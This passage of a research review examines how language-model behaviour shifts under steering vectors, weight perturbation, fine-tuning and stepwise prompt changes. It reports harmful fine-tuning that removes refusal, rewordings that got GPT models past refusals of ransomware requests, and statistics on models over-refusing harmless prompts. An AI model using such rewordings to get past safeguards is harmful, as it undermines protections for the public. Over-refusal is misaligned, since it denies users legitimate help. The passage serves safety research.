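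This seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's finding of no relationship between separation and steering success (a correlation of −0.045). However, they measured the average size of the difference between the two groups. Two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap if each is widely spread, so the two studies may have measured different things.

### Vectors that respond in reverse

Vectors that reliably distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it can still suppress the concept when added. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) steered individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, and looked for such vectors, which they call inverted-steering vectors.

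They found examples in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-14B and Olmo 3 7B for all five concepts they tried, including truthfulness, refusal and willingness to accept correction. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking answers with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Each increase in the vector's strength should have raised the model's preference for such answers, but lowered it instead.

Torop and colleagues selected three steering vectors with strong, consistent effects for each combination of model and concept, 45 in total. These examples show that such vectors exist in a range of models, but not how common they are. The smoothness of these curves also isn't evidence that steering is usually smooth, because the researchers selected only vectors with a consistent trend.

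Activity in the later layers is a clue to the cause. When the researchers added an ordinary vector at one head, the later heads that detect the concept usually responded as if the concept were present, whereas inverted vectors made them respond as if it were absent. Using this difference, the researchers correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors as ordinary or inverted without generating any text. When they steered many heads at once with a standard method, reversing the vectors classified as inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 tests.

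Anti-steerability and inversion need different fixes. If a vector has the wrong effect on every input, an operator can subtract it instead of adding it, but if it has the wrong effect on only 40% of inputs, subtracting it would correct those and cause the wrong effect on the other 60%.

### Curvature

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace some reversals to small parts of a steering vector. They define a loss L that is low when the steered model gives a high probability to a token that typically begins the desired reply. Changing the steering vector v by a small distance δ in a direction e changes this loss by approximately

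δ·(slope along e) + ½·δ²·(curvature along e)

The curvatures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. Where the curvature is high, the slope changes quickly, so a straight-line forecast is accurate only for small changes in v. In 36 combinations of model, behavior and layer, the largest curvature that Azizi and colleagues estimated was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest.

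They call the 15 directions with the largest curvatures "sharp". These made up only 1 to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length. Steering with this part alone reversed the intended behavior on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the combination. These percentages can overstate how often steering caused the reversal, because their measure counts an input as reversed whenever an undesired token ends up more likely than the desired one, even if it already was before steering. By the same measure, random directions usually reversed 60 to 86% of inputs.

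The tests on generated text are more convincing because they include the unsteered model. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests without steering. A standard vector meant to strengthen refusal reduced this to 36–44%, depending on the layer, while a cleaned vector, with the sharp part removed, raised it to 88–98%. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons, which also covered sentiment and honesty.

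Reversing the sign would not have been enough. At one layer in Qwen, subtracting the original vector also lowered the refusal rate, to 68%, compared with no steering. Refusal therefore peaked near m = 0 and fell in both directions. Curvature could produce this shape, because the second term of the approximation contains δ² and is therefore the same for δ and −δ.

The refusal scores rely mainly on keywords and 50 replies per setting. For Mistral-7B, the unsteered refusal rate was 12% when measured by keywords and 52% when judged by a language model. Curvature at one point is also not enough to determine whether the complete response curve has a narrow transition. That would require measuring the behavior at many strengths.

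### What separates smooth curves from abrupt ones

The range of strengths tested explains some of the differences between results. When steering the arithmetic neuron in Llama, a researcher who stops at a dose of 0.2 will see a flat curve, one who continues to 1.0 will see a sharp switch that levels off, and one who continues to 2.0 will see a rise followed by a collapse. Bas and Novak included strengths at which the text becomes incoherent, while Tan and colleagues stayed between −1.5 and 1.5 and summarized each result with a straight line, which cannot show a peak or a sharp step. Few studies report strengths in a unit like Liu's budget, so it is hard to tell which part of the curve most of them tested.

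Averaging can also hide abrupt switches. The nearly straight curve for Gemma averages over 100 harmless requests, so an operator can use it to predict how the overall refusal rate will change but can learn little from it about any particular request.

How abruptly a model changes also seems to depend on the type of behavior. Liu used the same kind of intervention and the same scale throughout, and found sharp switches for language and arithmetic but more gradual changes for refusal. This is possibly because languages and operations are mutually exclusive, while a reply can refuse part of a request, add a warning or ask for more information. The explanation is tentative because the comparison covers only a few neurons and the scoring was stricter for arithmetic than for refusal.

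The effect of increasing steering strength also differs between models. Gemma-3-4B collapsed at about a fifth of the dose needed to collapse the other models Liu tested. In Joad and colleagues' SAE experiments, stronger steering usually increased refusals in Gemma-2 but often reduced them in Llama. A smooth curve in one model therefore does not guarantee a smooth curve in another, or even for a different refusal direction in the same model.

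If behavior reverses only at high strengths, an operator can keep the monotonic-control assumption by keeping the strength below the peak. Anti-steerable inputs are a more serious problem because they can respond in the wrong direction even to weak steering, so limiting the strength does not help.

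## Experiments that interpolate or perturb model weights

A change to a model's weights affects its responses to every later prompt, unlike a steering vector, which acts only while it is being added to the activations. Researchers vary weights gradually either by blending two trained models and testing the blends, or by shifting one model's weights in some direction to see how far they can move before its behavior changes.

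### Loss barriers

The loss L of a model is its error on some set of data. For two models A and B, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, use this definition of the loss barrier:

barrier = max over α of { L(A + α(B − A)) − [(1 − α)·L(A) + α·L(B)] }

The term in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed at a constant rate from A to B. The table gives invented losses for two pairs of models, each with endpoint losses of 0.40 and 0.50.

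| α | Constant rate | Blends of pair 1 | Blends of pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.475 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first pair has a barrier of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. The second has a barrier of zero, because its blends are never worse than the constant-rate line.

Barriers can arise between two equally good models, A and B, because different neurons may perform the same function in each. If the first neuron responds to negation in A and the second does so in B, averaging the weights position by position mixes each model's negation neuron with an unrelated one. Reordering B's neurons to match A's can remove much of the barrier without changing B's outputs.

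Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with their neurons in the same roles, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Researchers therefore expected such models to be linearly connected, and experiments on image classifiers supported this.

### Clusters with different strategies

Juneja and colleagues found exceptions among text classifiers made by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model. In one task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. All the classifiers for a task started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data, and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer.

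The classifiers did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed widely on a diagnostic set of trick questions. For example, "The dog was scared by the cat" does not follow from "The dog scared the cat", but a classifier that only compares words will predict that it does. The researchers took the five best and five worst classifiers on these questions and interpolated between the weights of pairs of them. Interpolating between a good classifier and a bad one gave a higher loss on the ordinary test data than interpolating between two good ones or two bad ones.

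The classifiers formed two clusters when grouped by how well their weights blended. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. A classifier's cluster predicted its score on the trick questions much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. Clusters also predicted performance on a second task, recognizing paraphrases.

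This is evidence that a barrier can separate different ways of solving a task, but classifiers in the better cluster that lay closer to the boundary behaved slightly more like those in the other cluster. The clusters also differed somewhat in their ordinary test scores, so strategy was not the only difference.

### Behavior can change along a low-loss path

The absence of a barrier means only that the average error stays low on the data used to measure it. Within the word-matching cluster, ordinary loss stayed low, but Juneja and colleagues found that blends had a clearly lower loss on the trick questions than either original classifier. The blends' accuracy on these questions improved less consistently.

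In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of image classifiers independently, reordered their neurons to match, and blended their weights. In their widest standard setting, moving 10% of the way toward the other network raised accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points, but accuracy then dropped toward the midpoint. Moving the same distance in a random direction did not raise accuracy.

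The blend gave a different answer from the nearer network on about 120 of 10,000 test images. Roughly 60 answers went from wrong to right, 40 went from right to wrong, and the rest were wrong both times, so accuracy rose by only about 0.2 percentage points. These networks classify images, but opposite changes can cancel out in any average. A language model's refusal rate, for example, can stay level while the model starts refusing some requests and stops refusing others.

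*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* reports a larger change across blends of an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B (α = 0) and a version trained to reason at length (α = 1). The table gives results on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The last column appears to be the share of answers with an explicit thinking section.

| α | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Answers with thinking |
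|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% | 8,384 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 51.7% | 9,280 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 10,533 | 54% |
| 0.7 | 75.0% | 16,086 | 98% |
| 1 | 71.7% | 21,340 | 100% |

Accuracy and length change fairly gradually, but thinking goes from absent to almost universal between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7. Its transition width is therefore at most 0.4, half that of a straight line, and could be much smaller because the researchers tested only one value in between. The drop in accuracy at the end is about 8 of 240 answers, so it may be due to chance.

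The switching point also depends on the task. In a second pair of models, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an even blend used thinking in 71% of answers to grade-school problems and in none of the answers to AIME problems. If an operator chose α by testing easy problems, the model would behave differently on hard ones.

Some of the paper's evidence supports its emphasis on smoothness. At the token that opens the thinking section, the main direction of variation in the activations correlated with α at 0.974. The models' weights also have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, from which the paper infers that the models are linearly connected. But models with similar weights can still have a barrier between them, and the lack of any dip in accuracy between the endpoints is better evidence of linear connection.

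*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that small random changes to a model's weights often altered the wording and structure of an answer but left the final result correct. Whether behavior is constant along a path therefore depends on which aspect of it we measure.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the idea of a safety basin by pushing a single model's weights in random directions. They drew a random vector d and rescaled it separately for each layer i, whose weights are θ_i:

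d̂_i = (d_i / ‖d_i‖) · ‖θ_i‖

They then tested the model with weights θ + t·d̂. The step size t is relative to the norm of each layer's weights, so at t = 0.1 every layer moves by 10% of its own norm. This makes plots comparable between models with larger and smaller weights.

Peng and colleagues tested chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, taking 20 steps along each direction. At each step, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and used a keyword search to count replies without a refusal phrase as successful attacks. In all four models, the attack success rate hardly changed near t = 0 and then rose steeply, which they compare to a step function. They found the same shape when a language model judged the replies and when they used a second set of requests. The basin was wider in Llama-2-13B than in Llama-2-7B.

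With 20 steps between t = −0.5 and t = 0.5, neighboring points are about 0.05 apart, so a jump and a slope of that width would look the same in the plots. Decoding was deterministic, so a steep change in the average means most of the 80 requests switched at similar values of t.

Models outside the basin fail in different ways. When asked for a tutorial on computer viruses, Llama-2-7B refused at t = 0 and t = 0.25, complied fluently at t = −0.25, and produced nonsense at t = −0.5 and t = 0.5. Its answers to ordinary questions stayed fluent until t was beyond about 0.4 in either direction. The loss of refusal is therefore partly a real change in behavior, though at the outermost points the model no longer produces coherent text.

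Peng and colleagues also interpolated linearly between the weights of the base Llama-2-7B and its chat version. With the chat version's usual prompt format, blends close to the chat version were as safe as the chat version. This surprised them, because a little fine-tuning can undo safety training, which might suggest that safety drops sharply near the chat model's weights. The result for the base model is harder to interpret because it repeated parts of the system prompt, and the keyword search mistook this for refusal.

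### VISAGE

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE. If ASR(t) is the attack success rate in percent, then

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(t)] for t between −0.5 and 0.5, using only points where ASR(t) is below 100

They averaged the score over three random directions. A higher score means a safer neighborhood.

Taken literally, the condition at the end of the formula leaves out every point where the attack success rate is 100%, which makes VISAGE closer to a measure of the basin's depth than of its width. Suppose that two models have an attack success rate of 10% inside the basin and 100% outside, and that one basin reaches from t = −0.1 to 0.1 and the other from −0.4 to 0.4. Both models score 90. If the points at 100% were included, they would score 18 and 72. Peng and colleagues also describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest adding a separate measure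 of width.

They hoped the score would predict how well safety survives fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B scored 85.3, while Vicuna-7B scored 73.3 in one of the paper's tables and 77.4 in another. After fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples, the attack success rate on 520 requests was 85.2% for Llama and 89.2% for Vicuna. This order matches the prediction, but the comparison covers only two models, and both lost most of their safety.

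VISAGE also depends on the system prompt. Removing the prompt from an early version of Mistral-7B lowered the score from 74.1 to 20.8. The same weights can therefore be safe with one prompt and close to the edge of the basin with another.

### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues argued that the basin shape is specific to safety. Along one random direction, Llama-2-7B's scores on three multiple-choice subjects changed more gradually than its refusals, and its foreign policy score was slightly higher at t = 0.15 than at t = 0. The evidence for this general claim is thin because it comes from one model, one direction and three subjects.

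Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Peng and colleagues. They added random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and measured general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal. As σ increased, all four abilities stayed flat and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Peng and colleagues' capability scores, which depended on the likelihood of the answers, a quantity that varies smoothly. Their own scores counted completed tasks, and their curve for Qwen2.5-7B also became smooth when they switched to likelihoods.

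The sides of these basins are not vertical. These are Qwen2.5-7B's coding scores:

| Noise σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 11% | 0% |

The transition runs from about σ = 0.0031 to σ = 0.0056, almost half of the distance from σ = 0 to collapse. The decline steepens toward the end, but a user would notice coding getting worse well before it failed completely.

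Larger models had wider basins. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 barely had one, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. Basins also widened as a small GPT-2 model was trained. Activation plateaus similarly grow with model size and training, although a plateau concerns one prompt's activations, while a basin concerns scores over many prompts.

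The same general shape also appears in an image classifier. When Kiss and colleagues moved the classifier's weights in a random direction, up to five times the distance between two trained networks, accuracy stayed nearly constant at first and then fell sharply. Safety training is therefore not needed to explain a flat region with steep sides, though it may affect the region's width.

### Directions that leave the basin sooner

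Besides random directions, Chen and colleagues perturbed Qwen2.5-7B along the weight changes produced by different kinds of fine-tuning, rescaled to the same length as the random noise. The change leading to an official long-context version of the model gave a basin much like the random one. The direction from fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides. Along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful data, the model quickly lost its refusal behavior but kept its knowledge, mathematics and coding abilities.

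They then searched for the most damaging direction with gradient-based optimization. The smallest step they tested along it destroyed every ability, so no basin is visible in this direction.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the region as a "narrow safety basin". They define an alignment direction as the weights of the aligned chat model minus those of the unaligned base model. Llama-2-7B stayed safe under much larger changes along this direction than along directions from harmful fine-tuning.

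Even this direction has a limit, because moving far enough backward along it leads to the base model, which has had no safety training. Yang and colleagues also stress that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all pairs of directions are almost perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions, and the random directions they used had a similarity of only 0.008.

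Their fine-tuning method adds a penalty for movement away from the alignment direction:

total loss = task loss + λ·(size of the change perpendicular to the alignment direction)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When 10% of 1,000 training examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave unsafe replies to 17.6% of harmful requests. The penalty reduced this to 4.0% with the same accuracy on the intended task. When 20% were harmful, the rate fell from 46.8% to 6.0%. These results fit a direction-dependent basin, but the penalty may also help simply by limiting how far the weights move.

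Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The original example was writing code with hidden security flaws. They computed the direction in which training on such insecure code first moves the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, and did the same for secure code. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure-code direction than along the secure-code direction, while general knowledge was about equally robust along both.

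This could explain how a model loses its safety while keeping its abilities. However, the safety test only measured whether the model refused harmful requests, and misaligned models also give harmful answers to innocent questions. We also can't infer from one task's direction whether models trained on different harmful tasks end up in one connected region. To test this, researchers would need to interpolate between such models and check for misalignment at every α, because low training loss along the line would not be enough.

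### What random directions and straight lines reveal about fine-tuning

A model can withstand large random changes to its weights and still lose its safety after a tiny amount of training, because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Noise of size σ on each of n weights has a length of about σ·√n. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.003, this is 251, which Chen and colleagues use as the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the weights by only 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate, and fine-tuning on harmful data moved them by 0.071. All of these models would be inside the basin if only distance mattered.

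But a random perturbation barely moves the weights in any particular direction, so the random test doesn't come close to the weights that harmful fine-tuning produces. Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine similarity of two random directions as √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. A random perturbation of length 251 therefore moves the model only about 0.0024 along a given harmful direction, while the harmful fine-tuning moved it 0.071 along its own.

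The damage from fine-tuning can be concentrated in very few directions. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples can remove refusal. They also report that undoing the two strongest components of the weight changes restored refusal in some short fine-tunes.

Random noise does support a mathematical guarantee that covers every direction. Suppose a model has an average safety score p, between 0 and 1, when we add noise of size σ to its weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance D and we add the same noise afterward, the new average is at least

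Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score is 0.83 for D = 0.001, 0.61 for D = 0.003 and only 0.02 for D = 0.01. Even the harmful fine-tuning, at a distance of 0.071, lies far outside the range where this guarantee is useful.

Resistance to noise may still predict the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights at every step, which gave it a wider basin. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its loss on the original web text rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a normally trained model. They argue that damage from random noise is an upper bound on damage from harmless fine-tuning, but some of their results contradict this. A model trained with a form of dropout, which randomly disturbs the network during training, withstood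 noise better than the normal model. But when they fine-tuned both models the same distance on another set of web text, its loss rose more, to 10.42 compared with 8.53 for the normal model.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used VISAGE to compare fine-tuning on different parts of a harmless dataset. They sorted the examples by gradient, which measures how strongly training on an example changes the weights, and trained on 3,000 at a time. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B.

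| Training examples | VISAGE | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Random selection | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Large gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |

The order was the same in Llama-3.1-8B. The two measures are linked, because a higher attack success rate throughout the basin lowers VISAGE by the same number of points. In Qwen, though, VISAGE fell by 13 points after training on medium gradients, while the attack success rate rose by less than 4. Safety had therefore deteriorated more in models with nearby weights than in the fine-tuned model itself. An ordinary safety test would miss this because it evaluates only the fine-tuned model.

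Peng and colleagues saved Llama-2-7B after each of five rounds of training on 100 harmful examples and projected these versions onto the line from the first model to the last. The projections moved steadily out of the safety basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the training data, the model stayed in the basin and remained safe.

The projection is useful, but it leaves out any movement perpendicular to the line. A saved version that lies off the line can behave differently from the blend at the same α. If harmful fine-tuning removes refusal, it must end outside the basin, so a line to its endpoint must cross the basin's edge somewhere. We can't infer from that crossing when the model stopped refusing during training, or how abruptly. Finding that out requires testing the saved versions themselves at short intervals around the change.

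## Experiments that change the prompt step by step

Users and attackers can change only the prompt, and only in discrete steps. To vary a prompt gradually, researchers can blend the embeddings of two words before the first layer, which allows steps of any size but produces inputs that nobody can type. They can also write a series of real prompts with small differences between them, which keeps the inputs realistic but limits how precisely they can locate where the behavior changes.

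### Blending two words

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, replaced one word of a question with a blend of the embeddings of "apples" (α = 0) and "bananas" (α = 1). They tested six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. When the question was whether the blend is red, the answer passed smoothly from "yes" to "no" as α increased, but Llama-3-8B answered "yes" at every α when asked whether it is a fruit.

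Some blends led to an answer that fits neither word best. Asked for the most common color, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2 went from "red" to "green" to "yellow". Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit in between apples and bananas with a color of its own. There may be a simpler explanation, since both apples and bananas can be green. As described earlier, blending logits gives a geometric average of the two distributions, which favors answers that are plausible at both ends. These are invented probabilities:

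| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Bananas | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Ordinary average | 37.5% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Geometric average (α = 0.5) | 31% | 37% | 32% |

Green ranks first under the geometric average, and no new concept is needed to explain this. Blended embeddings still have to pass through the whole network, so this example only illustrates how a third answer can appear.

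A larger test used 50 pairs of words and four yes/no properties per pair. One property applied to both words, one to neither, and each of the other two to only one. Marro and colleagues moved between the words in 40 steps and divided each curve's steepest slope by its total range, so that a straight line would score 1. The average score was 6.2, with model averages from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3. For a logistic curve, a score of 6.2 corresponds to a transition width of about 0.18 of the distance between the words. The true widths may differ because half of the properties have the same answer for both words. Their curves can have a small range, and dividing by it makes small fluctuations look steep.

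In 21% of the tests, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 5 percentage points outside the range set by the two original words. A model's behavior on the two original words therefore does not always bound its behavior between them.

Marro and colleagues also faded words out instead of blending them. They gave each token s a duration d_s, normally 1, which multiplies its weight in attention:

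weight of token s ∝ d_s · exp(relevance of token s)

Llama 3 was given a sentence containing the word "apple" four times and asked how many fruits the sentence mentioned. As the durations of the words shrank, each number from 4 down to 1 was the top answer over some range, with continuous transitions between them. Across 200 such counting tasks, an average of 68% of the numbers from 1 to the true count became the top answer at some duration, compared with the 26% expected if the answer had never changed. A gradual change in the input can thus change the top answer in several steps.

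### When smooth and abrupt changes are compatible

These smooth transitions may be consistent with the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues reported and the sharpening that Backour measured, because a smooth curve can still be steep. A slope of 6.2 means that the largest of the 40 steps covered about 16% of the total change, which looks smooth on a plot. A width of 0.18 is also less than a quarter of a straight line's width.

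The remaining differences have several possible causes. Apples and bananas are similar, and Janiak and colleagues also found nearly straight curves for prompts with similar endings. Backour found stronger sharpening in larger models, while Marro and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters. They also plotted probabilities, whereas greedy decoding would have shown the answer changing suddenly.

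Both sets of experiments on word blends used everyday facts, so neither shows how refusal changes as a blend moves from a harmless word to a dangerous one.

### Series of real prompts

Cacioli asked five instruction-tuned models whether numbers from 4 to 20 have one digit or two, a question whose correct answer changes at 10. Gemma-2-9B switched sharply at 10, and Qwen2.5-7B switched late, at 11 or 12. Llama-3-8B's answers changed gradually and never crossed 50%, while Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini stayed near 50%.

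Gemma's switching point moved by more than two numbers when Cacioli reworded the question. Some movement is reasonable, because one version asked about "small" and "large" numbers, and there is no fixed boundary between the two.

**Increasing ambiguity.** In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions from supplied documents and should decline when the documents do not support an answer. They edited answerable questions and their documents to introduce ambiguities, contradictions, missing facts and other defects at three levels of intensity. A competent model should still answer at the low level and decline at the medium and high levels.

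Refusals increased from each level to the next, with the largest rise, 47 percentage points on average, between low and medium. A steep rise is desirable there because the correct behavior changes from answering to declining. GPT-4o switched too early, declining 62.8% of the low-level questions, which it should have answered, while missing only 4.3% of the cases it should have declined. Three levels are too few to measure a transition width, and the levels use different kinds of edits, so a "medium" defect is not simply a slightly worse "low" one.

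**Increasing harm.** *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 5,692 requests in 11 versions, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. One hundred people rated 150 of these prompts from 0 to 100. Their ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a rank correlation of 0.59), and they disagreed most about prompts with intended levels between 0.4 and 0.8.

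Given this disagreement, we cannot call an abrupt change in a model's refusal curve at level 0.6 misplaced just because some people would have put it elsewhere. The levels only rank versions by harm, so the step from 0.4 to 0.5 may be a larger change in harm than the step from 0.8 to 0.9. The 150 prompts include at most two versions of any request, so the ratings do not cover the full series for even a single request.

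Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did measure refusals in a different benchmark, also called *RefusalBench*, but at only three levels of risk. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, and each set requests the same protein-design task for different targets. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. They ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models.

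Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but a model can refuse often without distinguishing the levels well. Weidener and colleagues therefore used Youden's J, the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and one that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and did not detect more of the dual-use prompts.

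Half of the 18 frontier models also tended to give hedged, partial help with dual-use prompts. Scoring each reply as refused or not would hide this partial help. The studies leave a gap because *PluriHarms* has 11 levels but no refusal curve, and both benchmarks named RefusalBench have refusal rates at only three levels.

### Rewording a refused request

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested whether refusals depend on the wording of a request as well as its meaning. The study gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o variants of requests for malicious software and related texts, all of which the models had refused. Each request had 25 variants, which gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail, added restrictions, made the request hypothetical or moved it toward general concepts. Heverin read every reply and counted partial or full compliance as an escape from refusal.

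| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Base requests | 66 | 65 |
| Scored replies | 1,649 | 1,625 |
| Replies that were refusals | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Base requests with at least one escape | 31.8% | 27.7% |

The last two rows are compatible because each request had 25 chances to produce an escape. If GPT-4.1's escapes had been spread randomly across requests, about three quarters of the requests would have had at least one. But they were concentrated in 21 requests, which averaged about four escapes each. Most refusals were therefore stable under every variant tried, but a minority were close to a boundary.

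The content requested mattered more than the style of rewording. GPT-4.1 did not refuse 24.0% of the reworded requests for ransomware-related text, and GPT-4o did not refuse 16.0%. Neither model complied with any reworded request for malware code.

Heverin intended the variants to preserve the meaning, but some change what the user is asking for. A model that refuses to write an attack tool and then explains the general concept may be following a consistent rule. The study also doesn't compare the variants with repeated runs of the unchanged requests. The smaller models that Larsen tested sometimes changed their answers between identical runs, so some of the escapes could be due to chance.

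Tests on newer models include repeated runs. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave 7,664 prompts to six models in August 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan then repeated the refused prompts, except the clearly harmful ones, four more times. Depending on the model, 1.9 to 15.0% of the repeated prompts were sometimes refused and sometimes answered. These shares are rough, because they rose to 22–35% under a looser rule for replies on which the two judges disagreed.

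Jordan also took 265 of these unstable requests, which asked for something usable such as instructions or code, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on every try, compared with about 29 that Jordan would have expected if rewriting had made no difference. This is strong evidence that changing what a request asks for can move it far from the boundary. The experiment doesn't show whether rewording alone has this effect, and Jordan notes that a control with the same request in different words has not yet been run.

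*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of smaller models, comes closer to such a control. Adding a statement that the user had legal authority made models refuse legitimate requests about criminal cases more often. The researchers then paraphrased these statements and left the requests unchanged. Paraphrasing the statement about a lawyer barely changed the number of refusals in 200 requests for Llama (11 and 12) but raised it from 34 to 57 for the Swiss model Apertus. Paraphrasing the one about a supreme court lowered Gemma's refusals from 43 to 34. All the paraphrases tested still produced far more refusals than no statement, so the wording affected the size of the effect but not its direction.

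### Harmless requests near the boundary

The additional refusals in the legal study are examples of over-refusal, in which a model declines requests it should answer. Researchers test for it with safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The table gives refusal rates from Jordan's tests, counting only refusals written by the models themselves.

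| Test set | Label of its prompts | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% | 45.2% |
| PHTest (part) | Controversial | 3.0% | 4.4% | 8.4% | 20.1% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 80.8% | 82.1% | 97.4% | 97.8% |

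Over-refusal has almost disappeared on the older XSTest but remains common on newer sets with harder prompts. Models that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, so they may differ mainly in how early they switch from answering to refusing. Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off when steering models toward refusal.

However, every model refused more of the harmless FalseReject prompts than of the controversial PHTest ones, so refusals must depend partly on features other than the harm that people assign to a prompt. The test sets also contain unrelated requests, so a column of the table does not give a response curve for any one request.

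Models can over-refuse even when their task is only to judge the safety of prompts. When asked to predict the human ratings in *PluriHarms*, Claude Opus 4 refused in 14.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11.3%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never refused.

### What tests of deployed systems can establish

Tests of closed models are black-box tests, in which the experimenter sees only the prompts and the replies. They can show that a small edit changes what a deployed system does, and how often, but not that the edit moved the model's activations across a boundary, because the system may include components other than the model.

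Many providers run a separate classifier that can block a prompt before the model replies. Such a filter usually blocks prompts whose score passes a fixed threshold, so it can create a sudden switch even if the model's own chance of refusing changes gradually. It can also hide a switch in the model, because if it blocks every prompt beyond some point, the measured refusal rate is flat there regardless of what the model would have done.

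Jordan used the status codes returned with each reply to separate prompts blocked by the input filter from those the model refused. The filter blocked 794 prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets labeled harmless. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter blocked 17.4% of prompts and the model refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the filter. Haiku 4.5, from the same provider, had no input blocks, so its high refusal rates in the table have a different cause.

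The evidence is less direct without such codes. Weidener and colleagues attribute the many refusals from Anthropic's systems to the way users access the models, not to the models' weights. Almost all the refusals fell under one reason code, which suggests that they came from standard templates. In a smaller test with four alternative system prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Either a filter that ignores the system prompt or a model trained to refuse regardless of it would explain this stability.

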